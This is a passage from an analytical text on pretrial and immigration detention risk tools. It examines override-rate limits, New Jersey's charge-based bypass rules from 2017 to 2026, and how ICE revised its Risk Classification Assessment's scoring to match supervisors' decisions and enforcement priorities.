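Agencies usually try to control overrides by limiting their number. The Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006), a guide for places that screen arrested children, sets the limit at 15% of those who score below the detention cut-off. It warns that staff who exceed this limit are undermining the whole screening process. It recommends requiring specific written reasons and a supervisor's signature. It treats lists of mandatory detention cases separately and advises agencies to keep them short.

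Clark County, Nevada, was far above the limit when it tested a new tool in 2005. Staff detained 73 (64%) of the 115 children who had scored for release or an alternative programme, and released three of the 192 who had scored for detention. Dividing all 76 overrides by all 307 children gives a rate of 25%. A limit therefore means little unless the agency also specifies the denominator.

Some high override rates have practical causes. The guide mentions parents who can't be found and counties whose matrix recommends home confinement before they have a programme for it, so that children are detained by default. In Nebraska, the advocacy group Voices for Children reports that 578 of the 1,191 young people detained in the year to August 2014 had scored for release. The recorded reason for 66% of the overrides was "other", and the most common concern in that category was that the child might flee.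 Detention screening is already meant to measure the risk of missing court, so overriding the score for that reason may be another case of double counting.

Prisons use a score to decide how secure a person's housing should be. *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021) recommends that staff make professional overrides in 5% to 15% of cases, about half to raise the security level and half to lower it. Too many overrides make decisions inconsistent, while too few suggest that staff have stopped using their judgement, in which case some prisoners are probably at the wrong level.

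The UNM Institute for Social Research's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* covers 4,087 prisoners in February 2024. About half scored at the lowest custody level, but only 5% were housed there, so staff must have moved at least 1,863 people, or 46% of all prisoners, up from that level. This is well above the 5% to 15% range, though some of these moves may have been policy overrides, which the range does not cover.

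The strictest norm applies to PSA scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR) prohibits any policy that lets staff override the scoring. Its *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* also advises against "bump-ups" in the matrix, such as New Jersey's one-step increase for certain weapons charges.

Developers of other tools have suggested a maximum override rate of 10%, or perhaps 2% to 3%. All of these limits seem to be rules of thumb. According to Cohen and colleagues, no other suggestions exist, and nobody has yet determined the best rate.

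### How a few overrides lower the threshold

Only the prison norm includes a balance between overrides that raise the risk level and those that lower it, and this balance affects the threshold more than the total number of overrides does. Suppose the tool recommends detention for those of the 1,000 defendants from the first section whose risk is 30% or more, and judges follow the final recommendation. Officers override 80 cases, or 8%, which is within Virginia's allowance. Assume they have no extra information, so the people they pick are as risky as others with the same score.

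| Overrides | People detained | New arrests prevented | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 110 | 190 |
| 40 up from the 15% group, 40 down from the 30% group | 300 | 104 | 196 |
| 80 up from the 15% group | 380 | 122 | 258 |

Balanced overrides make the decisions slightly worse but leave the number of people in jail unchanged. When all 80 overrides are toward detention, the jail population rises by 27%. The extra detentions prevent 12 arrests and add 68 false alarms, or 5.67 false alarms per arrest prevented, the same ratio as lowering the threshold to 15% for everyone. If the 80 are everyone in the 15% group with a domestic violence charge, the effective threshold for domestic violence has fallen from 30% to 15%, while the published threshold of 30% still applies to everyone else.

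The result depends on what the officers are assumed to know. If they had correctly spotted 80 people whose real risk was 30%, they would have prevented 24 arrests and raised 56 false alarms, and the effective threshold would not have moved. A tendency to override upward is therefore a reason to check outcomes, but it doesn't prove that the officers are wrong.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

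The simplest explanation for a low override rate is that the tool is good and officers agree with it, but they may also be deferring to it. One Virginia officer told Riley that nobody should override an assessment, because a properly administered tool gives the best result. An officer who believes this will override a bad tool as rarely as a good one.

Alternatively, the agency may have changed the tool to match what officers were already doing, as US immigration officials did with their detention tool. In the example above, the agency could rewrite the matrix to recommend detention for the 80 domestic violence defendants. Overrides would fall from 8% to zero, and the same 380 people would be jailed.

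A low override rate can also mean that officers get the result they want without recording an override, by changing an answer or writing a persuasive comment. Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason not to ban overrides, since officers who can't openly depart from a score may manipulate it instead. A strict limit could have the same effect. APPR recommends that a neutral third party rescore randomly selected cases, which should catch some altered answers. Rescoring would not detect deference, because an officer who defers to the tool can answer every question correctly.

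## New Jersey: prosecutors ask for more detention recommendations

In 2017, New Jersey's prosecutors asked the state's courts to change the recommendation for everyone facing certain charges, whereas an officer who overrides a score changes the outcome for only one defendant. Over the next nine years, the courts and the legislature granted much of what the prosecutors wanted, almost all of it through bypass rules, which set the recommendation by charge without changing the scores.

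### The system in January 2017

New Jersey largely replaced money bail with risk-based release on January 1, 2017. Police there can charge someone by complaint-summons, which sends the person home with a court date, or by complaint-warrant, which keeps the person in jail for up to 48 hours while court staff prepare a PSA and a judge decides on release. To keep someone in jail until trial, a prosecutor must file a motion and show by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would be enough. Chief Justice Rabner (2018), in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes*, explains that the statute presumes release for every charge except murder and crimes that carry a life sentence.

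The Decision Making Framework's possible recommendations are release without monitoring, three levels of monitoring, the third level plus electronic monitoring or home detention, and No Release Recommended. A judge can reject the recommendation but must explain why. Rabner quotes the courts as saying that the framework depends mainly on the charge and on "the risk that the criminal justice system is willing to tolerate" for that type of crime. In terms of the cost rule, the courts accept less risk where they think a miss would do more harm.

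Under the framework's existing bypass rules, charges such as murder, manslaughter, sexual assault, first-degree robbery and carjacking led to No Release Recommended regardless of the scores. Prosecutors wanted the rules to cover more charges.

### The April 2017 letter

On April 7, 2017, Elie Honig, director of the state's Division of Criminal Justice, wrote to Judge Glenn Grant, who ran the courts' administrative office. Honig passed on complaints from police and prosecutors and asked for two changes (New Jersey Attorney General's Office, 2017). He wanted the PSA to count several gun offences and second-degree eluding (dangerous flight from police in a car) as violent. He also wanted the framework to recommend against release, regardless of score, for anyone charged with these offences or arrested while on pretrial release, probation or parole.

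Honig described eight cases. In one, a man had allegedly pointed a handgun at his stepdaughter's boyfriend. He scored 2 for failure to appear and 3 for new criminal activity, with no violence flag. Court staff recommended monthly reporting, and the judge agreed. Another man, found with a loaded handgun in a car, scored 1 on both scales and was released on a promise to return. A third, whose record barred him from having a gun, had allegedly thrown away a backpack with a pistol in it. He scored 3 on both scales.

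Prosecutors had not asked for detention in any of these three cases. Honig said the low scores and release recommendations "posed significant practical obstacles to detention". A prosecutor can legally file a detention motion for any eligible defendant, but prosecutors apparently did not file motions they expected to lose, so the recommendations affected who stayed in jail even before a judge considered detention. In three of the other five cases, prosecutors filed and lost.

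None of the eight summaries mentions a new arrest or a missed court date after the release that Honig objected to. The summaries are evidence that the alleged conduct was serious, but not that the PSA scored anyone's risk incorrectly. Honig wrote that the PSA and the framework undervalued the danger of gun cases. This could mean that gun defendants are arrested again more often than their scores predict, which the courts could check against their own records. It could also mean that when gun defendants are arrested again, the crime tends to be worse. In that case, a lower threshold for gun charges might be justified even if every score is accurate.

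Honig also complained that the PSA failed to account for crimes committed on pretrial release. This is only partly right, because the PSA already counts pending charges, and an automatic detention recommendation would count the same fact twice. The complaint is stronger for people on probation or parole, because the PSA has no item for either status.

### What the court approved and what prosecutors did themselves

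In mid-2017, the state's Supreme Court approved part of the request, as the New Jersey Judiciary's *Supreme Court Approves Changes to Pretrial Release Recommendations for Gun Crimes* explains. Thirteen weapons offences now led automatically to a recommendation against release. Eight of them fall under the Graves Act, New Jersey's law on mandatory prison terms for gun crimes, and the other five involve weapons such as explosives. Eight more weapons charges led to stricter monitoring. Defendants with charges pending from two earlier releases also got an automatic recommendation against release. (Rabner's opinion, a year later, counts seven weapons offences on the automatic list, perhaps because it groups some of them together.)

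Grant said the changes were based on "a review of empirical data" and on legitimate concerns within the criminal justice community. The Arnold Foundation, which created the PSA, had done an analysis, and the Attorney General's Office and the Public Defender's Office had joined the discussions. The announcement contains no figures from the data or the analysis, so outsiders could not tell how well either supported the new list.

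On May 24, with the April requests still pending, Attorney General Christopher Porrino changed the rules for police and prosecutors, which did not need the court's approval. The New Jersey Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Strengthens Bail Reform Directive* (2017) sets out several new presumptions, which prosecutors follow unless they have a reason not to. Some cover the same ground as the April requests, including the parts that the court did not grant:

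| April request: recommend no release for | Courts' framework, mid-2017 | Prosecutors' directive, May 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun offences | Some; others get stricter monitoring | Presume a detention motion for all Graves Act gun offences |
| Second-degree eluding | Not granted | Presume a detention motion |
| A new crime on pretrial release | Only with charges pending from two earlier releases | Presume a detention motion for any indictable crime |
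| A new crime on probation or parole | Not granted | Presume a detention motion for any indictable crime |

The directive also changed several score thresholds. Police had been told to presume a warrant for anyone with a score of 4 or more on either scale, and Porrino lowered this to 3. For first- and second-degree crimes, prosecutors had needed a 5 on one of the scales to presume a detention motion, but now a 4 for new criminal activity was enough. The directive also created a score-based presumption of detention motions for third- and fourth-degree crimes, starting at 5 for new criminal activity or 6 for failure to appear.

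Porrino (2017), in *Attorney General Law Enforcement Directive No. 2016-6 v2.0*, justified the new warrant threshold as consistent with the courts' framework, which already recommended monitoring at a score of 3. The argument makes sense because courts can impose monitoring only on people charged by warrant. But someone who scores 3 can then be jailed for up to two days to allow monitoring by a monthly phone call from court staff.

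The new warrant threshold had no obvious effect on the totals. According to the New Jersey Judiciary's report on the reform for 2022 to 2024, police charged 40,290 defendants by warrant in 2017, 40,750 in 2018 and 40,271 in 2019. Warrants rose from 29.0% to 32.2% of complaints, but only because the number of summonses fell. Since the old threshold applied for nearly five months of 2017, a large effect should have shown up in 2018. Police may already have been seeking warrants for many people who scored 3, or a general fall in arrests may have hidden the change.

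### How much weight a recommendation carries

The original court rule let judges treat any recommendation against release as prima facie evidence for detention, meaning evidence that is sufficient unless the defence answers it. Rabner recounts that in 2016 most members of the courts' criminal practice committee wanted more charges to carry a presumption of detention, partly to avoid long hearings. The statute did not provide for that, so they proposed the prima facie rule instead, over objections from the Public Defender and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

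The Supreme Court considered the rule in the case of Hassan Travis, who was charged with first-degree robbery. Travis had no convictions and no missed court dates, and scored 1 on both scales. The robbery charge alone led to a recommendation against release, and the trial judge cited that recommendation as one of several reasons for detaining him. In May 2018, the Supreme Court held that a recommendation based only on the type of charge cannot justify detention by itself, unless the statute presumes detention for that charge. The court also deleted the prima facie wording from the rule. Anyone in jail solely because of such a recommendation could ask for a new hearing, under a procedure that the New Jersey Judiciary (2018) published that month.

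Justice Barry Albin agreed but pointed to a remaining conflict. The legislature presumes release in robbery cases, while the courts' framework recommends detention, so a judge who follows the legislature has to explain why. Albin hoped the courts would reconsider the framework. In November 2024, it still automatically recommended detention for first-degree robbery.

### The courts' estimate of March 2022

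In March 2022, after several requests for data, the New Jersey Administrative Office of the Courts published *Graves Act Analysis*, which covers defendants charged by warrant in the first half of each year. It compared defendants facing Graves Act charges, called gun defendants here, with all the others. It followed released defendants until their case ended or until the following January 31. It counted a new arrest only if police charged a serious or weapons offence by warrant.

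| January–June | Gun defendants detained | Others detained | Released gun defendants rearrested | Released others rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48.8% | 15.4% | 71 of 861 (8.2%) | 5.7% |
| 2019 | 39.3% | 14.9% | 73 of 1,040 (7.0%) | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 44.4% | 16.1% | 78 of 852 (9.2%) | 7.4% |
| 2021 | 41.4% | 15.6% | 122 of 1,112 (11.0%) | 7.1% |

The series starts after the 2017 changes, so we can't use it to measure their effect. The largest change came between 2018 and 2019, when the detention rate for gun defendants fell by more than nine percentage points while the rate for other defendants hardly changed. Judges may have relied on charge-based recommendations and stopped after the Travis ruling in May 2018, but a change in the mix of gun cases could produce the same pattern.

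Prosecutors account for more of the gap in detention rates between gun defendants and others than judges do. In 2021 they filed detention motions for 79.4% of gun defendants and 38.0% of others. Since nobody can be detained without a motion, judges must have detained about 52% of the gun defendants who faced one, and 41% of the other defendants who did. Prosecutors were therefore about 2.1 times as likely to ask for detention in a gun case, and judges about 1.3 times as likely to agree.

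The courts also estimated what would happen if the law presumed detention for all gun defendants. Most of the 122 people in the 2021 group who were arrested again for serious offences would have been in jail instead, but so would most of the 990 others whom judges had released. At least 70% of the additional detainees would be Black. That is 8.1 needless detentions for each person kept from a serious rearrest, and the ratio was between 10 and 13 for the three earlier years. A legislator who thinks a serious rearrest is five times as bad as a needless detention should oppose such a presumption, and one who thinks it is 20 times as bad should support it.

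These ratios are rough. The courts followed people for 13 months at most and ignored lesser offences, so some of the 990 will have committed crimes that the analysis left out. But a presumption can be rebutted, so judges would still have released some people.

A gun charge does seem to carry some information about risk. Released gun defendants were rearrested for serious offences at a higher rate than other defendants, even though judges had already jailed about 40% of gun defendants, presumably including many of the most dangerous. But the charge is a limited marker, since 811 of the 933 people in the 2021 group who were rearrested for serious offences (87%) had no gun charge in the original case. The analysis also doesn't divide defendants by PSA score, so it can't show whether a gun defendant with a score of 1 is riskier than anyone else with a 1. Courts would need to know that to test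 Honig's complaint about prediction.

### The 2022 firearms statute

On June 30, 2022, the governor signed a law that tightened release recommendations for gun crimes but stopped short of presuming detention. Court staff must now recommend against release for any gun crime with a mandatory prison term, apart from a list of exempt charges (Grant 2022, *Criminal Justice Reform*). The exemptions include carrying a handgun without a permit and having a gun for an unlawful purpose, which still raise the recommendation by only one step.

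Some of the automatic recommendations were already in the courts' framework before they became statute. The main extension was to defendants charged with aggravated assault, burglary or kidnapping, who now get a recommendation against release if they also face any charge involving a gun, even one that would be exempt by itself.

The statute also partly restored the rule that the Supreme Court had deleted in 2018. If a judge finds probable cause for one of these gun crimes, the recommendation may again serve as prima facie evidence to overcome the presumption of release. Grant stresses that this is not a presumption of detention and that the prosecutor still has to prove the case for detention. But judges may treat only these recommendations as prima facie evidence, so in this respect the law gives more weight to the charge than to the measured risk. A recommendation against releasing a man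 with two scores of 1, an assault charge and a gun charge has this status, but one based only on scores of 6 on both scales does not.

### Burglary, car theft and the bills of 2026

Later changes dealt mostly with crimes that had become politically prominent. Legislative staff summarise a 2023 amendment on car theft as requiring pretrial detention for certain offences. The New Jersey Institute for Social Justice's *Testimony Opposed to A5189 S3777* (2023) objects that the car-theft bill would shift the presumption from release towards detention when car theft was already falling. The November 2024 framework has no step for car theft, so any such presumption operates outside the recommendation.

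At a hearing in March 2024, senators described the pressure on them (New Jersey Senate Judiciary Committee, *Committee Meeting of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2024). Senator Vin Gopal said that many residents had contacted him about car thefts and home invasions, and that local police blamed bail reform. He wanted to be able to assure residents that someone who had been arrested would not be back in the neighbourhood a week later. Senator Jon Bramnick said that safety was the first concern and that voters were not focusing on rehabilitation.

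That October, the legislature created the offences of home invasion burglary and residential burglary and added both to the Graves Act. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Directive #13-24* (2024) describes the courts' November changes as bringing their rules into line with the new law. Under the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework* (2024), home invasion burglary leads to No Release Recommended by itself, while residential burglary does so only alongside a gun charge. Either offence creates a presumption that police will charge by warrant.

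The next change lets prosecutors in gun cases ask for up to seven more days before the release decision, while a laboratory tests the weapon. It took effect on January 12, 2026, according to a notice to lawyers from Blee (2026), the courts' administrative director. The delay can keep people in jail whom the judge later releases. On November 20, 2026, Governor Sherrill signed a law that extends eligibility for detention to people charged with contempt for breaking certain victims' protective orders (Newsroom America, *New Jersey Governor Sherrill Signs Four Bills Into Law*, 2026).

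Legislators introduced several further bills on January 13, 2026. One would remove the exemptions from the 2022 gun law, according to LegiPlex's *New Jersey Senate Bill S456* (2026). Another would require a detention recommendation for certain repeat offenders, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A2511* (2026), and BillTrack50 lists a similar bill for those charged with a violent crime. According to BillTrack50's summary of another bill, judges would have to jail anyone who broke a release condition or committed a new crime on release, without first having to find that nothing else would work.

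The courts, by contrast, have made monitoring easier to reduce because they are short of staff. In its 2026 answers to legislators' budget questions, the New Jersey Judiciary reports that the number of defendants on monitoring rose from 18,741 in 2018 to 45,794 in 2025, or 115 for each member of staff. Since September 2024, a court rule has let judges reduce the monitoring level of people who comply with their conditions. A January 2026 directive from the Supreme Court of New Jersey requires the judge to hold a hearing if either side objects. Reducing monitoring in this way applies the capacity rule to supervision, and it affects only people whom a judge has already released.

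### One defendant from 2017 to 2026

The man who allegedly pointed a handgun at his stepdaughter's boyfriend was charged with aggravated assault, threats and two gun offences. Suppose police had arrested him under each version of the rules, with the same charges and the same scores of 2 and 3:

| Version | Rule that decides his case | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Matrix | Release, with one phone call a month |
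| Mid-2017 | Gun charge adds one step | Release, with one call and one meeting a month |
| August 2022 | Assault combined with a gun charge | No Release Recommended, which can be prima facie evidence |
| November 2024 | Same | Same |
| January 2026 | Same | Same, and the prosecutor can ask for up to seven more days before the decision |

The mid-2017 row assumes that the eight charges with stricter monitoring were the eight in the 2022 framework. By contrast, the man with the loaded handgun and two scores of 1 had no assault charge, and his main gun charges are exempt, so he moved up one step in 2017, from release without monitoring to a monthly phone call, and has stayed there. S456 would apparently move him straight to No Release Recommended.

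Without a bypass rule or a violence flag, a defendant needs a 6 on one of the scales to get No Release Recommended. With a bypass rule, the threshold is effectively 1. The Judiciary told legislators that among people released from 2021 to 2023, about 61% of those with a 6 for new criminal activity faced a new charge before trial, compared with about 12% of those with a 1. If gun defendants behave like everyone else with the same score, recommending detention at a 6 makes sense if a miss is at least 0.64 times as bad as a false alarm. Recommending it at a 1 makes sense only if a miss is at least 7.3 times as bad.

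A bypass rule can't make the PSA look less accurate, because the courts test only the scores, not the recommendations. They confirm that people with higher scores have higher rates of new charges and missed court dates, and on that basis they say the tool works as designed. It would pass the same test if the framework recommended detention for every gun defendant in the state.

### Accountable correction or displaced risk

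One can see New Jersey's changes as accountable corrections. Honig made the request in writing, gave reasons, and sent copies to the Public Defender and the ACLU. The Supreme Court granted only part of it and announced the result. The later gun and burglary changes followed votes in the legislature, and anyone can compare the published versions of the framework. Apart from the violence flag, the PSA doesn't account for how much harm a new crime would do, so someone has to judge that separately. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges moved the effective threshold without any change to the statute.

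Critics can reply that a public process doesn't make the rule a good one. For the listed charges, a defendant's measured risk no longer affects the recommendation, even though New Jersey set up the system to base release on risk. Because gun charges trigger the rule, it also falls more heavily on Black defendants, even if officials apply it identically to everyone. About 72% of gun defendants in 2021 were Black, compared with 51% of other defendants charged by warrant.

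Both readings seem correct but incomplete. The procedure was open, and the changes replaced measured risk with a judgement about seriousness. That judgement could be correct, but neither Honig's letter nor Grant's directive states how many needless detentions are worth accepting to prevent one serious crime.

There has also been little follow-up. When legislators asked how well each amendment had worked, the Judiciary answered that there were "no known metrics" for this. It could report only that, of 146 charges brought by warrant under the listed gun statutes in the year to June 2025, 74 were against defendants whom judges detained. It did not know how many of the defendants had faced a detention motion, or whether some of them accounted for several charges.

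Overall detention has changed less than the rules might suggest. Rabner reports that judges granted 8,043 detention motions in 2017, or 57% of those they decided. The New Jersey Judiciary's preliminary figures for people arrested in 2024 show 7,832 granted, or 62%. Figures from the Supreme Court of New Jersey for the first half of 2025 also show 62%. Judges could be detaining more gun defendants and fewer others without the totals showing it, but the courts have not published detention rates for gun defendants since the 2022 law took effect.

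## US immigration detention: a tool rewritten to match practice and policy

New Jersey changed its threshold publicly by adding to the charges that trigger a recommendation against release, without changing the scores. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people whom the government wants to deport, changed the points, cut points and matrix of its own tool out of public view. One of its stated aims was to have supervisors override the tool less often.

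The tool is called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA). *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) traces it to a 2009 report by Dora Schriro, a former head of Arizona's prisons. Schriro found that ICE had no procedure for measuring whether someone was likely to flee or to endanger the public. She recommended a risk tool, partly so that ICE would detain fewer people without criminal records. ICE started using the RCA in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and was using it nationwide by the end of January 2013. From then on it guided decisions about 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

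### How the rules became public

Most of what outsiders know about the RCA comes from a lawsuit that *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes in detail. In autumn 2014, Evans, Koulish and three colleagues asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs ICE, for the tool's rules and results. DHS replied that it had no records on how the tool scored risk, although officials had described the tool to Congress and the press. The researchers sued in federal court in Minnesota in February 2016. They signed a settlement in January 2017, the day before Donald Trump took office, because they feared that his administration would want to renegotiate.

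DHS then released more than 1,700 pages of rules, memos and training material, a spreadsheet of point values, and summary results for 1.4 million assessments. The researchers had also asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors and the evidence behind each change, but received neither. The settlement made DHS certify that it had produced everything it had on certain subjects. Evans and Koulish explain in their guide to the records that if a document on one of those subjects is not in the release, it does not exist. The certified subjects included guidance on overrides but apparently not the evidence for the scoring, so that evidence could still exist, although ICE had a good opportunity to produce it during the lawsuit if it did.

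### Two scores and a matrix

An ICE officer first checks for "special vulnerabilities", such as pregnancy, serious illness or being the main carer for a child. The tool then checks whether the law requires detention, a bypass rule that covers most people. In Koulish and Evans's data, about 18% of people were subject to mandatory detention because of the government's grounds for seeking to deport them, usually certain crimes. About 55% more were in fast-track removal procedures. The scores could therefore affect the outcome for about a quarter of the people assessed.

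The public-safety score runs from 0 to 53. The charge that brought the person to ICE's attention adds 2, 4, 6 or 7 points, depending on its severity. Drunk driving and domestic violence add 7, the same as homicide, even without a conviction. Past convictions also add points, with older ones adding fewer. In the first version, a suspected gang affiliation added 7.

The flight score goes up for signs that someone might disappear and down for ties to the community. In the first version, having no stable address added 2 points and a final removal order with no appeal pending added 5. Living with immediate family took off 1 point, and having a US citizen spouse or child took off 2.

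ICE made at least 19 versions of the rules between 2012 and 2016, but Evans and Koulish group them into three periods, because most of the important changes came in January 2014 and February 2015. These were the cut points:

| Version | Public safety: low | Medium | High | Flight: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 11 | 12 or more | −5 or less | −4 to 1 | 2 or more |
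| January 2014 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 8 | 9 or more | −2 or less | −1 to 2 | 3 or more |
| February 2015 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 8 | 9 or more | 1 or less | 2 to 8 | 9 or more |

For each pair of levels, the matrix gives one of four recommendations: release, "supervisor to determine", "detain, eligible for bond", or detain without bond. In the table below, "bond" means "detain, eligible for bond" and "detain" means detain without bond.

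| Public safety | Flight | 2012–2013 | January 2014 | February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor | Release | Supervisor |
| Low | High | Bond | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor | Supervisor | Supervisor |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor | Supervisor | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
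| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

The officer records whether they agree with the recommendation, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A supervisor who departs from the recommendation must explain why in writing. If the recommendation is "supervisor to determine", the supervisor can decide either way without a written explanation, and the decision does not add to the override rate.

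### A man with a score of 9

Suppose police charge a man with drunk driving. He has lived in the US since 2005, and no law requires ICE to detain him. The charge adds 7 points to his public-safety score. A conviction from three years ago, for an offense that ICE consistently rated as low severity, adds 2, for a total of 9.

He lives with his family (−1), has been at the same address for years (−1) and has a daughter who is a US citizen (−2). He has valid identification (−1) and a lawyer (−1). Officers count drunk driving as part of a history of drug use, which adds 1. His flight score under the first version is −5, just enough for the low level.

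| Version | Public-safety level | Flight score and level | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Medium | −5, low | Supervisor to determine |
| January 2014 | High | −10, low | Detain, eligible for bond |
| February 2015 | High | −3, low | Detain |

In January 2014 ICE lowered the start of the high public-safety level from 12 to 9, which put him in it. ICE also doubled the credit for his community ties, but this didn't help him because he was already at the lowest flight level. In February 2015 ICE changed the matrix, while his public-safety score and both of his levels stayed the same.

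The difference between the last two rows is larger than it looks. ICE's original formula set bond at $1,000 for each point of the two scores combined. If ICE was still using it in 2014, this man's bond would have been below the legal minimum of $1,500, so he could probably have paid and gone home. Without a bond from ICE, he would have to request a hearing before an immigration judge, which often takes weeks, and many detainees have no lawyer to make the request for them. Judges have denied bond in about 54% of such hearings since 2001, and the median bond after a hearing is $8,000.

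### Changes in the lenient direction

ICE loosened the tool's rules as well as tightening them, although the title *Manipulating Risk* suggests a steady tightening. In January 2014 ICE lowered the severity of petty larceny, burglary, illegal re-entry and several kinds of fraud, and cut the points for gang affiliation from 7 to 5. It tripled the credit for a stable address and for living with family. The tool now recommended release for people with low public-safety risk and medium flight risk, whose cases supervisors had previously decided. ICE also stopped automatically recommending detention for some people who had returned after a deportation, if they had a special vulnerability and were not scored as a high public-safety risk.

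A person with the same traffic record could fare better or worse depending on the version of the tool. Someone with two recent convictions for driving without a licence scored 4, which was rated low in 2013 but medium in 2014 because ICE had moved the cut point. In February 2015 ICE created a new "lowest" severity level worth 0 points and put most traffic offences in it, which made the same driver low again. Many states did not give licences to people without legal status, so this change probably helped a lot of people who posed little danger.

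On balance, the January 2014 version favoured people with families and no criminal record and treated people with a record more harshly, as ICE intended. Whether it was stricter overall depends on who was being arrested, and ICE was arresting many people with records.

### From override rates to cut points

By February 2013, only weeks after the national launch, supervisors were overriding 25% of the tool's recommendations. Evans and Koulish found ICE's own figures on what the tool had recommended and what supervisors had decided:

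| Outcome | Recommended | Decided |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Supervisor to determine | 20% | n/a |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |

The tool recommended bond for 33% of people but only 15% got it, so supervisors must have overridden the bond recommendation in at least 18% of all cases. This accounts for most of the 25%.

The most common reason for overrides was a fault in the tool. It recommended bond for people in expedited removal, a fast-track procedure in which the law requires detention, and supervisors corrected it. The overrides exposed this mistake, as they are supposed to, and later in 2013 ICE changed the rule so that the tool automatically recommended detention for this group.

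Drunk driving was the second most common reason, and it is harder to defend. Supervisors refused the recommended bond in about 30% of cases with a drunk-driving charge or conviction. Some field offices automatically detained everyone in this group, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had already told staff that the RCA did not replace local guidance on bond, although a standard tool could have been a reason to make the offices consistent. The agency planned to check that the scores for drunk driving matched its policy and to "make scoring changes, if necessary".

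ICE then revised the scoring in January 2014. It told its field offices that the changes responded to officers' feedback and that the new version would fit better with its priorities and with "the actual Detain/Release decisions" that staff were making. It expected supervisors to need fewer overrides as a result, and said that fewer people would score low on public safety.

Under the first version, for example, a single recent drug possession charge was worth 2 points, which counted as low risk. If the person also had strong community ties, the tool recommended release, and a supervisor who wanted to detain them had to explain why. ICE then raised the charge to 4 points, except for marijuana, and lowered the top of the low-risk range to 3. Either change alone would have left the person at low risk, since 4 was low under the old cut point and 2 was low under the new one. Together they moved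 the person to medium risk, and if flight risk was low or medium, the recommendation became "supervisor to determine". The supervisor could now detain the person without giving a reason, and the decision would no longer count as an override.

ICE was trying to reduce overrides by changing the RCA's scoring to match supervisors' decisions, rather than by getting supervisors to follow the score. It checked whether supervisors agreed with the tool, but did not validate it against missed hearings or new crimes. This makes the override rate a poor measure of how good a tool is. If supervisors detain too many people, a tool adjusted in this way will recommend detaining too many people and still have a low override rate.

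### The case for following the supervisors

One could reply that supervisors have information that the tool lacks. The RCA left out several facts that ICE considered relevant, including how long someone had lived in the US lawfully, whether they came as a child, and whether they qualified for a visa as a crime victim. If experienced staff keep rejecting a recommendation for one type of case, that is at least a reason to review it, and they were right about expedited removal.

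ICE does not seem to have looked beyond the disagreement itself. The records that Koulish and Evans analysed include nearly 37,000 releases between 2012 and 2016, so ICE could have compared how people with different scores behaved after release. Evans and Koulish found no sign that it did, and no sign that people whom the tool had called low risk had committed new crimes. The facts that the tool left out, such as long lawful residence, also seem mostly to favour release, whereas supervisors mostly used their discretion to detain. Without outcome data, ICE could not apply the cost rule or tell a supervisor's insight from a local habit.

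The supervisors were also not neutral judges of the tool, and a high override rate might have been partly a protest. The National ICE Council, the union for the agency's officers, strongly opposed risk assessment because it threatened to reduce officers' power. One of the tool's original designers told Koulish and Evans that field administrators had resisted the director of ICE.

Evans and Koulish also argue that the scores were not about danger because the RCA treated drunk driving differently when it recommended how secure a detained person's housing should be. For that recommendation, it dropped the special 7 points for drunk driving and scored the offence by its ordinary severity. They conclude that the designers knew the 7 points were inflated. But the difference has a more innocent explanation. A drunk driver endangers other people on the road, and that danger is absent in a detention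 centre. The same is true to some extent of domestic violence, where the likely victim is at home. It would therefore make sense for either offence to count for more in a decision about release than in one about housing, though this doesn't settle whether drunk driving should count for as much as a homicide.

### February 2015: scores that follow enforcement priorities

In November 2014 President Obama announced that immigration enforcement would concentrate on "felons, not families". His Secretary of Homeland Security, Jeh Johnson, set priorities that included people with serious convictions but also people who had entered without authorisation since the start of 2014. ICE rewrote the RCA to fit these priorities, and its guide to the new scoring shows each priority next to the recommendation the tool would typically give.

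The flight score changed the most. Entering without authorisation after January 1, 2014 now added 14 points, enough alone to put someone well inside the high level. Abusing a visa added 7. ICE stopped counting many of the factors one would expect to predict flight, such as breaking the terms of a previous bond or ignoring an earlier removal order. It also stopped giving credit for having a lawyer, a work permit or a pending application, and cut the credit for family and a stable address back to 1 point each.

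A hypothetical woman arrived without authorisation in February 2014 and has no criminal record. She lives with her family and has been at the same address for more than six months. ICE puts her into ordinary court proceedings rather than a fast-track procedure. In December 2014 she would have scored −7 (−3 for living with family, −3 for the address and −1 for having relatives nearby), and the tool would have recommended release. A year later, still at the same address, she would have scored 14 − 3 = 11, which is high, and the tool would have left the decision to a supervisor. Under the later scoring, a man who had come in 2005 and once skipped bond would have been rated low.

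ICE kept the public safety cut points but added drug distribution and weapons offences to the charges worth 7 points. It also raised suspected gang affiliation from 5 points to 9, which was enough on its own for the high level. Officers could record an affiliation based on a claim by an untested informant. In one of the manual's training examples, ICE instructed officers to score a man as affiliated even though he had distanced himself from the gang he was close to as a teenager.

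Evans and Koulish consider this version unconstitutional. Immigration detention is civil, so the government may not use it as punishment. The Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to prevent flight and danger, but a person's date of entry measures neither. In their view, the tool's risk rating by then measured how much the government wanted to deport someone.

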